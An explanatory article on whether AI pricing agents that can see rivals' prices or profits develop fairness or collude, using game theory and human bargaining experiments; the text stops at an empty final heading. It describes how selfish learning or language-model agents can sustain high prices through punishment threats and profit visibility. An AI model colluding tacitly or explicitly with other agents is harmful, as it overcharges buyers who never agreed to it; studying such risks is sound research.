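# Fairness and collusion among AI agents that can see each other's outcomes

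## What does it mean for AI agents to see each other's outcomes?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions with little or no human direction. When several agents share a market, a game or a task, each may learn something about how the others are doing. In a pricing experiment described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, put three to eight selling agents into one market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each pursued its own profit. In one version, the agents could not message each other privately, but they could read a public board of listings. The board showed prices but not profits, so a seller could see what a rival charged but not, at least directly, what the rival earned.

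Researchers want to know whether agents that can see one another's outcomes begin to give weight to them. The agents might seek equal shares, hold back whoever is ahead, or side with their rivals against customers. An agent's payoff is what it earns in a game or market. Economists call behaviour other-regarding if an agent acts as if another's payoff mattered in itself, whether the aim is to raise it, lower it or make payoffs equal. A purely selfish seller also watches its rivals, because their prices affect its own sales, so watching rivals is not evidence of other-regarding behaviour.

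### Levels of visibility

Outcome visibility is how much an agent can see of the others' results. For example, suppose three sellers of the same good each decide how much to produce. The price is 15 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Economists call this a Cournot market. In a Bertrand market, such as Anthropic's, sellers choose prices instead of quantities. If seller A makes 3 units, B makes 4 and C makes 5, total output is 12, the price is 3, and the profits are 9, 12 and 15. After such a round, seller A might see any of the following.

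| Level of visibility | What seller A sees |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | It earned 9 |
| A total | The market produced 12 units |
| Others' actions | B made 4 units, C made 5 |
| Rank | It came third of three by profit |
| Others' payoffs | B earned 12, C earned 15 |

Most of these levels occur in published designs. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents built on language models see the level of a shared energy reserve, but not each other's private states or any history of who contributed or withdrew energy. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares agents that see each rival's action with agents that see only the aggregate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), pricing programs see every seller's recent prices but not rivals' profits. In the basic version, they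 see prices from only the previous round. A prompt in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) includes the other model's current balance.

Another version of that prompt tells the model that others it meets later will see its choices. Being told this may change how the model behaves, which is a separate effect from how it responds to what it sees.

Rank shows the order of the agents' payoffs but not the size of the gaps between them. Seller A comes third with 9 whether the other two sellers earn 12 and 15 or 900 and 1,000.

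### Displayed and inferable payoffs

An agent can often work out payoffs it isn't shown. Seller A made 3 units and earned 9, so the price must have been 3 and total output 12. Its two rivals therefore made 9 units and earned 27 together, an average of 13.5 each. Seller A can tell that it earned less than their average, but not which rival earned more. If it also sees that B made 4 units and C made 5, it can calculate both profits exactly. With only one rival, Seller A could have calculated that rival's profit from its own.

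These calculations assume that A knows how the price forms and what its rivals' costs are. Suppose C pays 2 for each unit. C then earns 5, not 15, and seller A, judging by output alone, wrongly believes that it earns less than C. Yao and colleagues describe a shortcut that language models take when they lack such information, which is to assume that a rival's circumstances match their own.

*Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment*, by Nikiforakis, tests whether people behave differently when the same information is displayed differently. Participants form groups of four, and each receives 20 units of experimental money. Each decides how much to pay into a common account, and everyone receives 0.4 times the group's total in return. If three people pay in all 20 and the fourth pays nothing, the total is 60 and each gets 24 back. The contributors end with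 24 and the free rider with 44. Before deciding whether to pay to punish one another, some groups see the list of contributions (20, 20, 20, 0) and others see the list of payoffs (24, 24, 24, 44). Anyone can calculate one list from the other, so standard theory predicts the same behavior in both cases. Any difference must come from what the display makes salient or easy to compare.

### A reward in training and a score in the context

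How a rival's payoff could matter depends on the kind of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions raise a number, its reward. Calvano and colleagues use a simple variety, Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with a value Q for each action in each situation. After every round it revises one entry:

new Q = (1 − η) × old Q + η × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation)

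Here π is the profit the program has just earned, δ is the weight it puts on the future, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far a single round can move the entry. The "situation" consists of past prices, so rivals' prices determine which part of the table the program uses. The formula does not include rivals' profits, so if the program learns to respond to its rivals, it does so only because some responses earn it more.

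A designer can include other agents' payoffs in what an agent observes, which helps it predict which actions will earn reward, or in the reward itself, which changes what it learns to pursue. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) does both. Its agents observe a running total of every player's rewards, in which older rewards count for less, and they lose reward when the totals diverge, under a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt devised for people. Because the designers built in this inequity aversion, a willingness to give up some payoff to narrow a gap, the agents' behavior isn't evidence that agents become fair without such help.

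A language-model agent receives instructions and observations as text and chooses its actions based on them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) write in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that older pricing algorithms need long training before they price sensibly, while a language model can start work without explicit instructions on how to act. The agent's goal is also given as text, and Yao and colleagues ask some agents to maximise profit in the current round and others to maximise total profit over all rounds.

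In most such experiments, the model does not change during play. Seeing a rival's balance in its context, the text it is given, can affect its next choices but has no lasting effect. Those choices also depend on what the model learned earlier, partly from human writing, so a displayed score may prompt a habit of fairness that no round of the game rewarded. The two kinds of agent also overlap, because developers train language models by reinforcement learning too. When they use a score as the reward, it does change what the model learns.

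### Nash equilibrium, repeated play and social dilemmas

Without seller C, the example has the same payoffs as a two-agent game in Yao and colleagues. If A and B each make 5 units, the price is 5 and each earns 25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can earn more by changing only its own output. Against a rival that makes 5 units, a seller that makes x units earns x × (10 − x), which is highest when x is 5.

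Both would earn more if both made less. At 3.75 units each, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns 28.1. This is the joint-profit maximum, the outcome a monopolist would choose. But a seller whose rival makes 3.75 units can expand to 5.625 and earn 31.6, which leaves the rival with 21.1. This is a social dilemma because each seller gains by acting selfishly, but both lose if both do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes the same tension in terms of the sacrifices individual agents must make for the group to avoid a collective loss.

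In a single round, selfish sellers end at 5 units each, but repeated rounds can lead them to produce less. Suppose each seller threatens to return to 5 units for good if the other raises output. A seller who raises output then earns about 3.5 more in the current round and 3.1 less in every later one. If each round counts for δ times as much as the one before it, holding back is better once δ exceeds roughly 0.53. The threat stops working when both sellers know which round is the last. No punishment can follow that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before.

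Neither seller gives any weight to the other's payoff in its calculation. A wholly selfish agent can show restraint if it can detect cheating, and with two sellers the market price is enough to reveal it. So restraint between rivals is poor evidence that either cares what the other earns.

### What counts as a fair division

People call several different divisions "fair." Suppose A and B can earn 60 together if they agree, but without agreement A would earn 30 and B 10. An equal split gives each 30, so A gains nothing by agreeing. An equal-gains split gives each what it would earn alone plus half of the extra 20, so A receives 40 and B 20. A proportional split follows some measure of size or contribution. If the measure is what each would earn alone, the ratio is three to one, so A receives 45 and B 15. In the resource game of Yao and colleagues, the measure is bids, and an agent that places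 two thirds of them receives two thirds of the resource.

An agent can aim for an equal split if it knows the other agent's payoff. To aim for equal gains, it must also know what the other would earn without an agreement, which a display of current earnings does not show.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal a set of payoffs is. It is the sum of the payoff gaps between all pairs of agents, divided by the number of agents times the total payoff. For the three sellers with 9, 12 and 15, the gaps are 3, 3 and 6, so the coefficient is 12 / (3 × 36), or 0.11. Equal payoffs give 0. If one of three agents takes everything, the coefficient is 0.67, and this upper limit approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Hughes and colleagues report equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which would be 0.89 for the three sellers.

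The formula requires non-negative payoffs. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for an apple and can lose 50 to a fine, so a group that fines heavily may have a total near or below zero, where the coefficient means little. The coefficient also does not reveal motive. Two identical sellers have a coefficient of 0 both at the Nash equilibrium, where neither considers the other's profit, and at the joint-profit maximum.

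### Collusion and its victims

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation at the expense of someone else. That harm to others separates collusion from other cooperation. When the two sellers each cut output from 5 units to 3.75, their joint profit rises by 6.25. Their buyers' benefit, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 50 to 28.1. The agents' numbers would all stay the same if A and B were instead two boats on a shared fishing ground, with hours of fishing in place of output and a catch per hour of 15 minus the total hours. The same restraint would then raise the total catch from 50 to 56.25, and no buyer would be overcharged. An agent that learned to hold back in the fishery would harm buyers if it did the same in the market.

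Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate or agree, and tacit when they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a private side channel as an example of explicit collusion, and setting prices from public market information alone as an example of tacit collusion. Competition law developed around explicit agreements, which Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) illustrates with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to plan a joint price rise. Programs that adjust prices to market data can collude without such a meeting.

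Researchers disagree about whether high prices alone amount to collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) treats profits above the Nash level as something that only collusion can produce. Calvano and colleagues argue that sellers may also charge too much because they have failed to learn what is most profitable. For them, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes it unprofitable to undercut the others, and a program with no memory of past prices cannot operate one. Theirs is the better test of what the agents have learned, although buyers pay the same high price in either case.

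The usual measure is the collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − Nash profit)

If A and B each make 4.5 units, the price is 6 and each earns 27. The index is then (27 − 25) ÷ (28.125 − 25), or 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is full collusion. Sellers that compete harder than at the Nash equilibrium get a negative figure. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses prices in place of profits, which gives the same conduct a score of (6 − 5) ÷ (7.5 − 5), or 0.40. Figures from the two versions are not comparable, because profit changes little near its peak and sellers collect most of the gain from collusion well before they reach the monopoly price.

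An average also does not show which agents gained. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) calculates each agent's gain before averaging. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) shows why this matters, since individual gains of 0.1 and 0.1, of 0 and 0.2, and of −0.1 and 0.3 all average 0.1. In the two-seller market, when one seller expands to 5.625 units while the other still makes 3.75, the index is 0.44, even though the second seller earns less than it would at the Nash equilibrium.

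## Why would seeing another's payoff change behaviour?

A seller that learns what its rival earns might change its behaviour because it dislikes the gap between their earnings, because it treats the rival's success as evidence of what works, because the figure reveals that the rival has broken a truce, or because equal earnings are an obvious arrangement to settle on. Only the first reason is other-regarding, since the other three could also apply to a seller that cares only about its own profit.

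A market with two sellers is enough to compare them. A and B each decide how much of the same good to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing.

| Situation | A makes | B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| A's best deviation from it | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
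| Price equal to cost | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Guilt and envy

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, describe a person who cares about money but dislikes unequal outcomes. If A earns x and B earns y, A's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The envy parameter α applies when A is behind, and the guilt parameter β when A is ahead. With more than two players, each term becomes an average over the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. At β = 1/2, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. At β = 1, the person would throw a dollar away to narrow the lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this implausible, so they keep β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would pay a dollar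 to reduce a richer rival's payoff by 1.25 dollars. They also rule out negative β, which would mean enjoying a lead, although they believe that some people do.

To see what these preferences do in the market, suppose both sellers make the same amount q. If A makes slightly more, it moves ahead, since both sell at the same price. Per unit of extra output, A's profit changes by 12 − 3q and B's by −q. A seller that is ahead gives its own profit a weight of 1 − β and its rival's a weight of β, so expanding does not pay if

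(1 − β)(12 − 3q) − βq ≤ 0, which means q ≥ 12(1 − β)/(3 − 2β)

If A makes slightly less, it falls behind. It then gives its own profit a weight of 1 + α and B's a weight of −α, and cutting back does not pay if

(1 + α)(12 − 3q) + αq ≥ 0, which means q ≤ 12(1 + α)/(3 + 2α)

Any output between these two limits is a Nash equilibrium of a single round if every seller chooses it. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2012), in *Experimental Cournot Oligopoly and Inequity Aversion*, prove the general version for any number of sellers with the same costs, though they call guilt "compassion."

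For selfish sellers both limits equal 4, the ordinary Nash output. Guilt of β = 1/2 lowers the bottom limit to 3, so two such sellers can collude fully in a single round, without threats or messages. Envy of α = 1 raises the top limit to 4.8, where the price is 2.4 and each seller earns only 11.52. Inequity aversion can therefore support higher prices through guilt or lower prices through envy, so knowing that a seller dislikes inequality does not tell buyers which to expect.

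The limits don't predict which of the possible outcomes will happen. The table below compares a selfish seller with one that has α = 1 and β = 1/2.

| B makes | Selfish A's best reply | Inequity-averse A's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

A selfish seller cuts back when its rival expands. Between 3 and 4.8 units, the inequity-averse seller matches its rival instead, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Two sellers with strong guilt who both expect 4 units will make 4 units, just as two selfish sellers would. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma with two choices. In the model, cooperation depends less on how altruistic players are than on what they believe about each other.

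If either A or B is selfish, the range of possible outputs narrows to just 4 units each, because the seller with the least guilt sets the lower limit and the one with the least envy sets the upper limit. İriş and Santos-Pinto show that as more sellers join, each with randomly drawn guilt and envy parameters, the range shrinks towards the ordinary Nash output, because at least one seller is likely to be nearly selfish. Full collusion also requires more guilt when there are more sellers. İriş and Santos-Pinto give β = 1/2 without restricting it to two sellers, but their formula divides a seller's concern among all its rivals, so with four sellers β must be 3/4.

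### When fairness has no grip

Inequity aversion changes behaviour only where a single player can reduce the inequality. Fehr and Schmidt illustrate this with the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third, because rejection makes the two equal. But if several proposers compete to share the sum with one responder, the winning offer is the entire sum, however much the proposers dislike inequality. None of them can prevent an unequal result, so each tries to win.

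Markets in which sellers set prices work much like that bidding contest. Suppose A and B sell identical goods and all buyers go to the cheaper seller. At a price of 6 they earn 18 each, but A can take almost all 36 by undercutting slightly, leaving B with nothing. Guilt deters A only if 36 − 36β is no more than 18, so β must again be at least 1/2. Santos-Pinto (2007), in *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition*, derives the general threshold, 1 − 1/n for n sellers, and concludes that inequity aversion should rarely matter in such markets. With a milder guilt of β = 1/4, sellers who choose quantities could cut output to 3.6 units each, but sellers who choose prices would still end up at a price of zero.

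That all-or-nothing result depends on buyers switching sellers for the smallest saving. If the goods differ and a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers, mild guilt can restrain a seller a little.

### Does the payoff have to be on display?

A seller with Fehr-Schmidt preferences needs to know what its rival earns. But Fehr and Schmidt point out that people who know how choices determine payoffs can calculate the distribution themselves, as A can here from the price. Their model therefore predicts that displaying B's profit will not change A's behavior.

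If A's behavior does change, A may never have made the calculation or may not have known B's costs, or seeing B's payoff may have led A to start comparing itself with B. Fehr and Schmidt consider it an empirical question whom people compare themselves with, and they expect the answer to depend partly on which other people are salient. In their own analysis, they assume that participants in an experiment compare themselves with everyone else in the same game.

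### Shares, totals and kindness

Other models of social preferences give different answers in the same market. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a player cares about its own payoff and its share of the total, and for any given payoff it prefers an equal share. Of the three sellers in the previous section, who earned 9, 12 and 15, the one with 12 has exactly a third of the total, so its utility is the same as if all three had earned 12. With Fehr-Schmidt preferences of α = 1 and β = 1/2, it loses 1.5 to envy of the richest and 0.75 to guilt towards the poorest, which leaves a utility of 9.75. A Bolton-Ockenfels seller also needs to know only the total profit, while a Fehr-Schmidt seller needs to know each rival's profit.

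Bolton and Ockenfels found that the preferences in their model do not change output in a Cournot market with identical sellers. Santos-Pinto traces this to how the model treats very small departures from equality. Suppose both sellers make 3 units and A raises its output to 3.1. Its profit rises by 0.29 and it moves 0.59 ahead of B. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a guilt weight of 1/2 subtracts 0.295 from A's utility, just enough to cancel the gain. In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, A's share of total profit rises from 50 to 50.8 percent, and for a small enough step the discomfort is always smaller than the extra profit. A therefore raises its output, and collusion breaks down. Although both models describe an aversion to inequality, only the Fehr-Schmidt model allows these two sellers to collude in a one-round game.

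Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, doubted that people care mainly about payoff gaps. Participants in their experiments were more willing to make sacrifices to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than to reduce differences. They were also less willing to sacrifice for people who would not do the same, and they sometimes punished unfair behavior. Hashidate uses a much simplified version of such preferences, in which a player's utility is its own payoff plus a fixed fraction w of the other's. In the two-seller market, each seller then produces 12/(3 + w) units. At w = 1 each produces 3 units, which is full collusion. Each seller's output stays below 4 for any positive w, so this kind of concern never produces the low prices that envy can.

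How a seller behaves depends greatly on whose payoffs it counts. At 3 units each, the sellers earn 36 together and their buyers' benefit is 18, for a total of 54. These two figures are 32 and 32 at 4 units each, and 0 and 72 at 6 units each. A seller that wanted the largest total for everyone would cut the price to zero, while one that counted only the sellers' earnings would keep the price at 6. An agent that sees its rival's earnings but nothing about its customers has the information to be generous only to its rival.

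Kindness can also depend on how much a rival produces. In Santos-Pinto's model, managers have a view of how much a rival can fairly produce. They value the rival's profit if it produces less than that, and want to reduce its profit if it produces more. Suppose A and B each regard 5 units as the other's fair output, and each weights the other's profit by half the shortfall. At 3 units each, the shortfall is 2 and the weight is 1, so neither wants to change its output and the price stays at the monopoly level. Santos-Pinto notes that this restraint looks exactly like collusion to an outsider who doesn't know the managers' preferences. If the managers think a fair output is below 4, they produce more in the same model than at the Nash equilibrium.

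### Copying the higher earner

A seller that doesn't care what its rival earns can still use the rival's payoff as information about what works. Copying whichever seller earns the most is called imitation of the best, and in a Cournot market it severely reduces all the sellers' profits.

Suppose both sellers make 3 units until A tries 4.5. A earns 20.25 and B 13.5, so B copies A. The price falls to 3 and each earns 13.5, so B has gained nothing by copying. If B then tries 5.5, the price is 2 and B earns 11 against A's 9, so A copies B and each earns 5.5. The process continues until each makes 6 units and the price is zero. A seller that then cuts back to 5 units raises the price to 1 and earns 5, but its rival earns 6, so the cut looks like a failure and the seller reverses it.

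The seller with the larger output earns more, because both receive the same price. But comparing their profits doesn't show how much the larger output lowers that price. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that imitation in a Cournot market of identical sellers leads to the Walrasian outcome, in which price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including ones in which several users draw on a common resource. Imitation benefits buyers in a market, but on a shared fishing ground it leads to overfishing, and there are no buyers to benefit.

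Imitation requires an agent to know what the others did and which of them did best. If sellers are identical, seeing outputs is enough, since the one that made more also earned more. If their costs differ, they need to see payoffs or at least ranks. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that the theory no longer predicts the competitive outcome when costs differ even slightly. For example, suppose A and B each make 5 units, but only B pays a fixed cost of 1 each round. If A cuts its output to 4.9, it earns 10.29 and B earns 9.5. B then copies the cut, so imitation can lower output as well as raise it. In the paper's experiments with people, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

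Friedman, Huck and colleagues point out that imitation appeals most to players who know little about the game but can see others' choices and success. Their participants were drawn to imitation at first but learned to do something else, so a market that looks competitive early on may not stay competitive.

Wanting to be ahead pushes sellers in the same direction as imitation, but for a different reason. In *Mixed motives in a Cournot game*, Riechmann (2006) combines sellers that maximise profit with sellers that maximise relative profit, and finds that output settles between the Nash and competitive levels. In the two-seller market, suppose B cares only about how far it is ahead of A. B's best output is 6 units whatever A does, so a selfish A does best by making 3. The price is 3, A earns 9 and B earns 18. B earns as much as it would under full collusion, because A produces less in response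 to B's fixed output. If both sellers behave like B, each makes 6 units and neither earns anything.

### Watching for cheating

Economists use the term "trigger strategy" for the previous section's threat to return to the Nash output for good after any cheating. In this market, a seller that deviates from 3 units gains 2.25 once and loses 2 in every later round. Selfish sellers can therefore collude if δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, as before. Here δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before it, which can represent patience or the chance that another round will follow.

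With two sellers and known demand, a seller can detect cheating from the price alone. But if demand sometimes weakens, a price drop from 6 to 4.5 could mean either that A made 4.5 units or that A kept to 3 and buyers wanted less. B's own profit is 13.5 either way, so B cannot tell whether to punish A. B can tell if it sees A's profit, which is 13.5 if demand was weak and 20.25 if A cheated. Showing selfish sellers each other's profits can therefore make collusion easier without making them care about fairness.

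Social preferences and punishment can also reinforce each other. With guilt of β = 1/4, A's best deviation from 3 units is only 4, which earns A 20 and leaves B with 15. Guilt reduces the value of that outcome to A to 18.75. Reverting to 4 units each then deters cheating once δ reaches 3/11, or about 0.27. Envy also helps, although in a single round it can only lower prices. Two sellers with α = 1 and no guilt can credibly threaten to move permanently to 4.8 units each, where each would earn 11.52. This harsher threat deters cheating once δ reaches about 0.26. Similarly, Santos-Pinto reports that managers who return kindness and unkindness need less patience than purely selfish ones to collude in a repeated Cournot market, under plausible ideas of what is fair.

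This overlap makes some familiar evidence hard to interpret. İriş and Santos-Pinto cite laboratory Cournot markets, studied by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which pairs of sellers sometimes colluded and groups of four or more never did. They treat this as evidence for inequity aversion, whose influence shrinks as sellers are added. But selfish sellers would also find it harder to collude in larger groups. In the market above, the δ they need to sustain collusion rises from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.61 with four.

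### Equal profits as a place to settle

Patient sellers have many possible truces. They could make 3 units each and earn 18 each, or A could make 2.8 and B 3.2, for profits of 16.8 and 19.2. Either arrangement gives both sellers more than the 16 they earn at the Nash equilibrium, but each prefers the one that favors itself, and they cannot bargain without messages. An equal split is what economists call a focal point, a solution that stands out because each seller can expect the other to think of it too. A purely selfish seller may therefore aim for equal profits simply because it expects its rival to settle there.

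When sellers are identical, equal outputs mean equal profits, so seeing outputs is enough to find the focal point. When costs differ, sellers must know each other's profits or costs to aim for equal profits. İriş and Santos-Pinto cite a study by Selten and colleagues of a 20-round market with unequal costs, in which players often tried to earn equal profits. They see this as a sign of inequity aversion, and their model produces equal profits in a single round if the low-cost seller feels enough guilt and the high-cost seller enough envy. But players who meet for 20 rounds can also threaten each other, so equal profits may instead have been the outcome they found easiest to agree on.

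The size of the cost difference can help to distinguish guilt from a focal point. Suppose B pays 0.3 for each unit while A still pays nothing. A earns 16.8 at the Nash equilibrium, and each earns about 17.5 if they split profits equally at a price of 6, so a selfish A could accept the split. If B instead pays 1.5 per unit, A earns 20.25 at the Nash equilibrium and no more than about 15.5 from any equal split, so a selfish A would refuse, however patient it was. If A accepted equal profits anyway, guilt would be a much better explanation than a focal point.

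### What an outcome reveals about its cause

Equal profits between identical sellers fit any motive. The level of output narrows the possibilities, but not to one.

| Each makes | Each earns | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | Guilt of 1/2 or more; concern for the sellers' total profit; returned kindness; selfish sellers who punish cheating |
| 4 | 16 | Selfish sellers in a single round; inequity-averse sellers who expect 4 units |
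| 4.8 | 11.52 | Envy of 1 or more; imitation that is still under way |
| 6 | 0 | Imitation; sellers that care only about being ahead |

Prices are high only in the top row, and that row has the most explanations. An experimenter can eliminate some of them by changing the rules. If sellers who know that a round is the last still make 3 units, fear of punishment is not restraining them, though guilt could be. An experimenter can also show each seller its rival's output but hide the rival's costs. Selfish sellers can then still catch a cheat, but sellers that care about the gap in profits no longer know how large it is. This test fails if they assume that the rival's costs match their own.

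## What happens when people see each other's earnings?

Many experiments with people keep the rules of a game fixed and change only what the players know about each other's payoffs. These changes often affect how people play, but the direction varies from game to game. Most of them would make no difference if people cared only about their own money and calculated perfectly.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

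*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a bargaining game that Roth and Malouf designed in 1979 to test this. Two people at separate computer terminals send each other messages and try to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player has their own cash prize, and each ticket they get gives them a 1 percent chance of winning it. If time runs out without a deal, neither wins anything. A player who cares only about winning wants as many tickets as possible, whatever the prizes are. Standard theory therefore predicts a 50-50 split, whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

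In one version the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. The eight pairs whose players knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs that knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize received 34.6 more tickets on average, a split of roughly 67 to 33. Equal expected winnings would have required 75 to 25. The actual split gave the players expected winnings of about $0.84 and $1.23, compared with $0.63 and $1.88 under an equal division of tickets. When both prizes were $1, knowing both made no difference.

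*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that pairs with unequal prizes tended to settle near either equal tickets or equal expected money, so the average combines two different kinds of agreement. Pairs who bargain in person may reach more similar agreements. In an experiment by Nydegger and Owen, ten pairs sat at a table and divided 60 chips, which they knew were worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Every pair gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player got 40 cents.

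Not every visible gap has this effect. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews an experiment that stated the prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, split the tickets about equally, however unequal the numbers of chips. Players who also knew the cash values moved towards equal money, as before. The first group could have made the same arguments about chips that the second made about money, so the groups behaved differently because of what the numbers meant to people.

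### Who needs to know

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested which player's knowledge of the prizes affected how two players divided 100 lottery tickets. One player could win $20 and the other $5, so equal expected winnings meant 20 tickets for the first and 80 for the second. Agreements clustered around that division only if the $5 player knew both prizes. If only the $20 player knew them, the usual agreement was still to split the tickets 50-50.

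Richer players who knew about the gap did little to close it, but they may still have felt guilt, which would have had to be very strong to change what they did. Giving up a ticket cost the $20 player 20 cents in expected winnings and gave the other player only 5 cents. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, that is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.8. Much weaker envy is enough to have an effect. An equal split of tickets is worth $10 to one player and $2.50 to the other, and a $5 player with α above 1/3 would rather have no deal. With α = 1, the player would hold out for two thirds of the tickets.

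Another explanation, from Crawford's (2013) lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, is that shared ideas of fairness serve as focal points. On this account, bargainers choose an equal split of the money if both can work out what that is, and otherwise an equal split of the tickets. When both players knew that only the $20 player had seen both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most accepted 50-50. Crawford argues that people who were simply trying to be fair would not have withheld the information. The $20 players' silence supports the focal-point explanation but does not rule out envy among the $5 players.

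Knowing more also made some bargaining fail. *Nash Bargaining*, another set of lecture slides, gives the share of pairs that reached no agreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who had this information | Players were unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

In the worst case, the $20 player honestly doubted that the other's prize was so small, and the $5 player could not tell whether this doubt was a bluff. In the right-hand column, seeing the other prize changed how players divided the tickets, but Roth calculates that the extra failures cancelled out, on average, what $5 players gained from better deals.

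People also compare themselves with others in the same position. *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) reports an experiment in which responders learned the average offer before they accepted or rejected their own. Offers and the likelihood of rejection both rose, by about as much as when responders learned the size of the sum being divided. A dislike of earning less than other responders cannot easily explain the rejections, because a person who rejects a low offer falls even further behind them. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people object to departures from a norm of equity.

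### How strong are envy and guilt?

Fehr and Schmidt based their estimates of α and β on ultimatum games that other researchers had run. Accepting a share s of one dollar is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to a responder, who therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). For α of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, the cut-offs are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 4/9. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent of people have these values of α, which roughly reproduces how often people reject low offers.

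Guilt has to be estimated from proposers' offers. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half. One with less guilt weighs the gain from a lower offer against the risk of rejection. With the responders just described, such a proposer does best by offering 1/3 if β is below about 0.235 and 4/9 if it is between 0.235 and 1/2. Fehr and Schmidt assigned these three groups β values of 0, 0.25 and 0.6, with shares of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The averages are 0.85 for α and about 0.32 for β.

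An offer therefore reveals only a range for β, and the outcomes of other games can depend on where in that range a person falls. In the two-seller market of the previous section, full collusion in a single round required both sellers to have a β of at least 1/2. Two sellers drawn at random from this population would both meet that threshold 16 percent of the time. With four sellers, the threshold was 3/4. The ultimatum offers are consistent with everyone in the top group having a β of exactly 0.6, in which case no four-seller market can collude, but also with some having 0.8, in which case a few can.

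Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, argued that the data did not justify the distribution Fehr and Schmidt had chosen. They also objected to how Fehr and Schmidt used it to explain other games, including the assumption that the people with the most envy also have the most guilt. Fehr and Schmidt replied that they meant the numbers as a simple approximation and that the theory's main predictions did not depend on the exact values.

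Later work supports part of each position. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, measured both parameters in the same people and found no clear correlation between them. The model predicted the behavior of whole groups fairly well but individuals' behavior much less well. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences*, combined estimates from many experiments and obtained averages of about 0.4 for α (envy) and 0.3 for β (guilt). The guilt average is close to the original guilt estimate, while the envy average is about half the original envy estimate.

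The parameters can also shift with experience. In one version of the ultimatum game, 200 participants answered offers on behalf of another person, the "teacher," and learned after each answer what the teacher would have preferred. Half of them had a teacher who rejected both offers that were too low and offers that were too generous to the teacher. When these participants later played for themselves, they rejected offers of 70 or 90 cents out of a dollar more often than before, while participants whose teacher objected only to low offers did not. People can therefore acquire an aversion to being ahead by learning that someone else has it. The experiment measured the change immediately afterwards, so it does not show how long the change lasts.

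### Markets with visible profits

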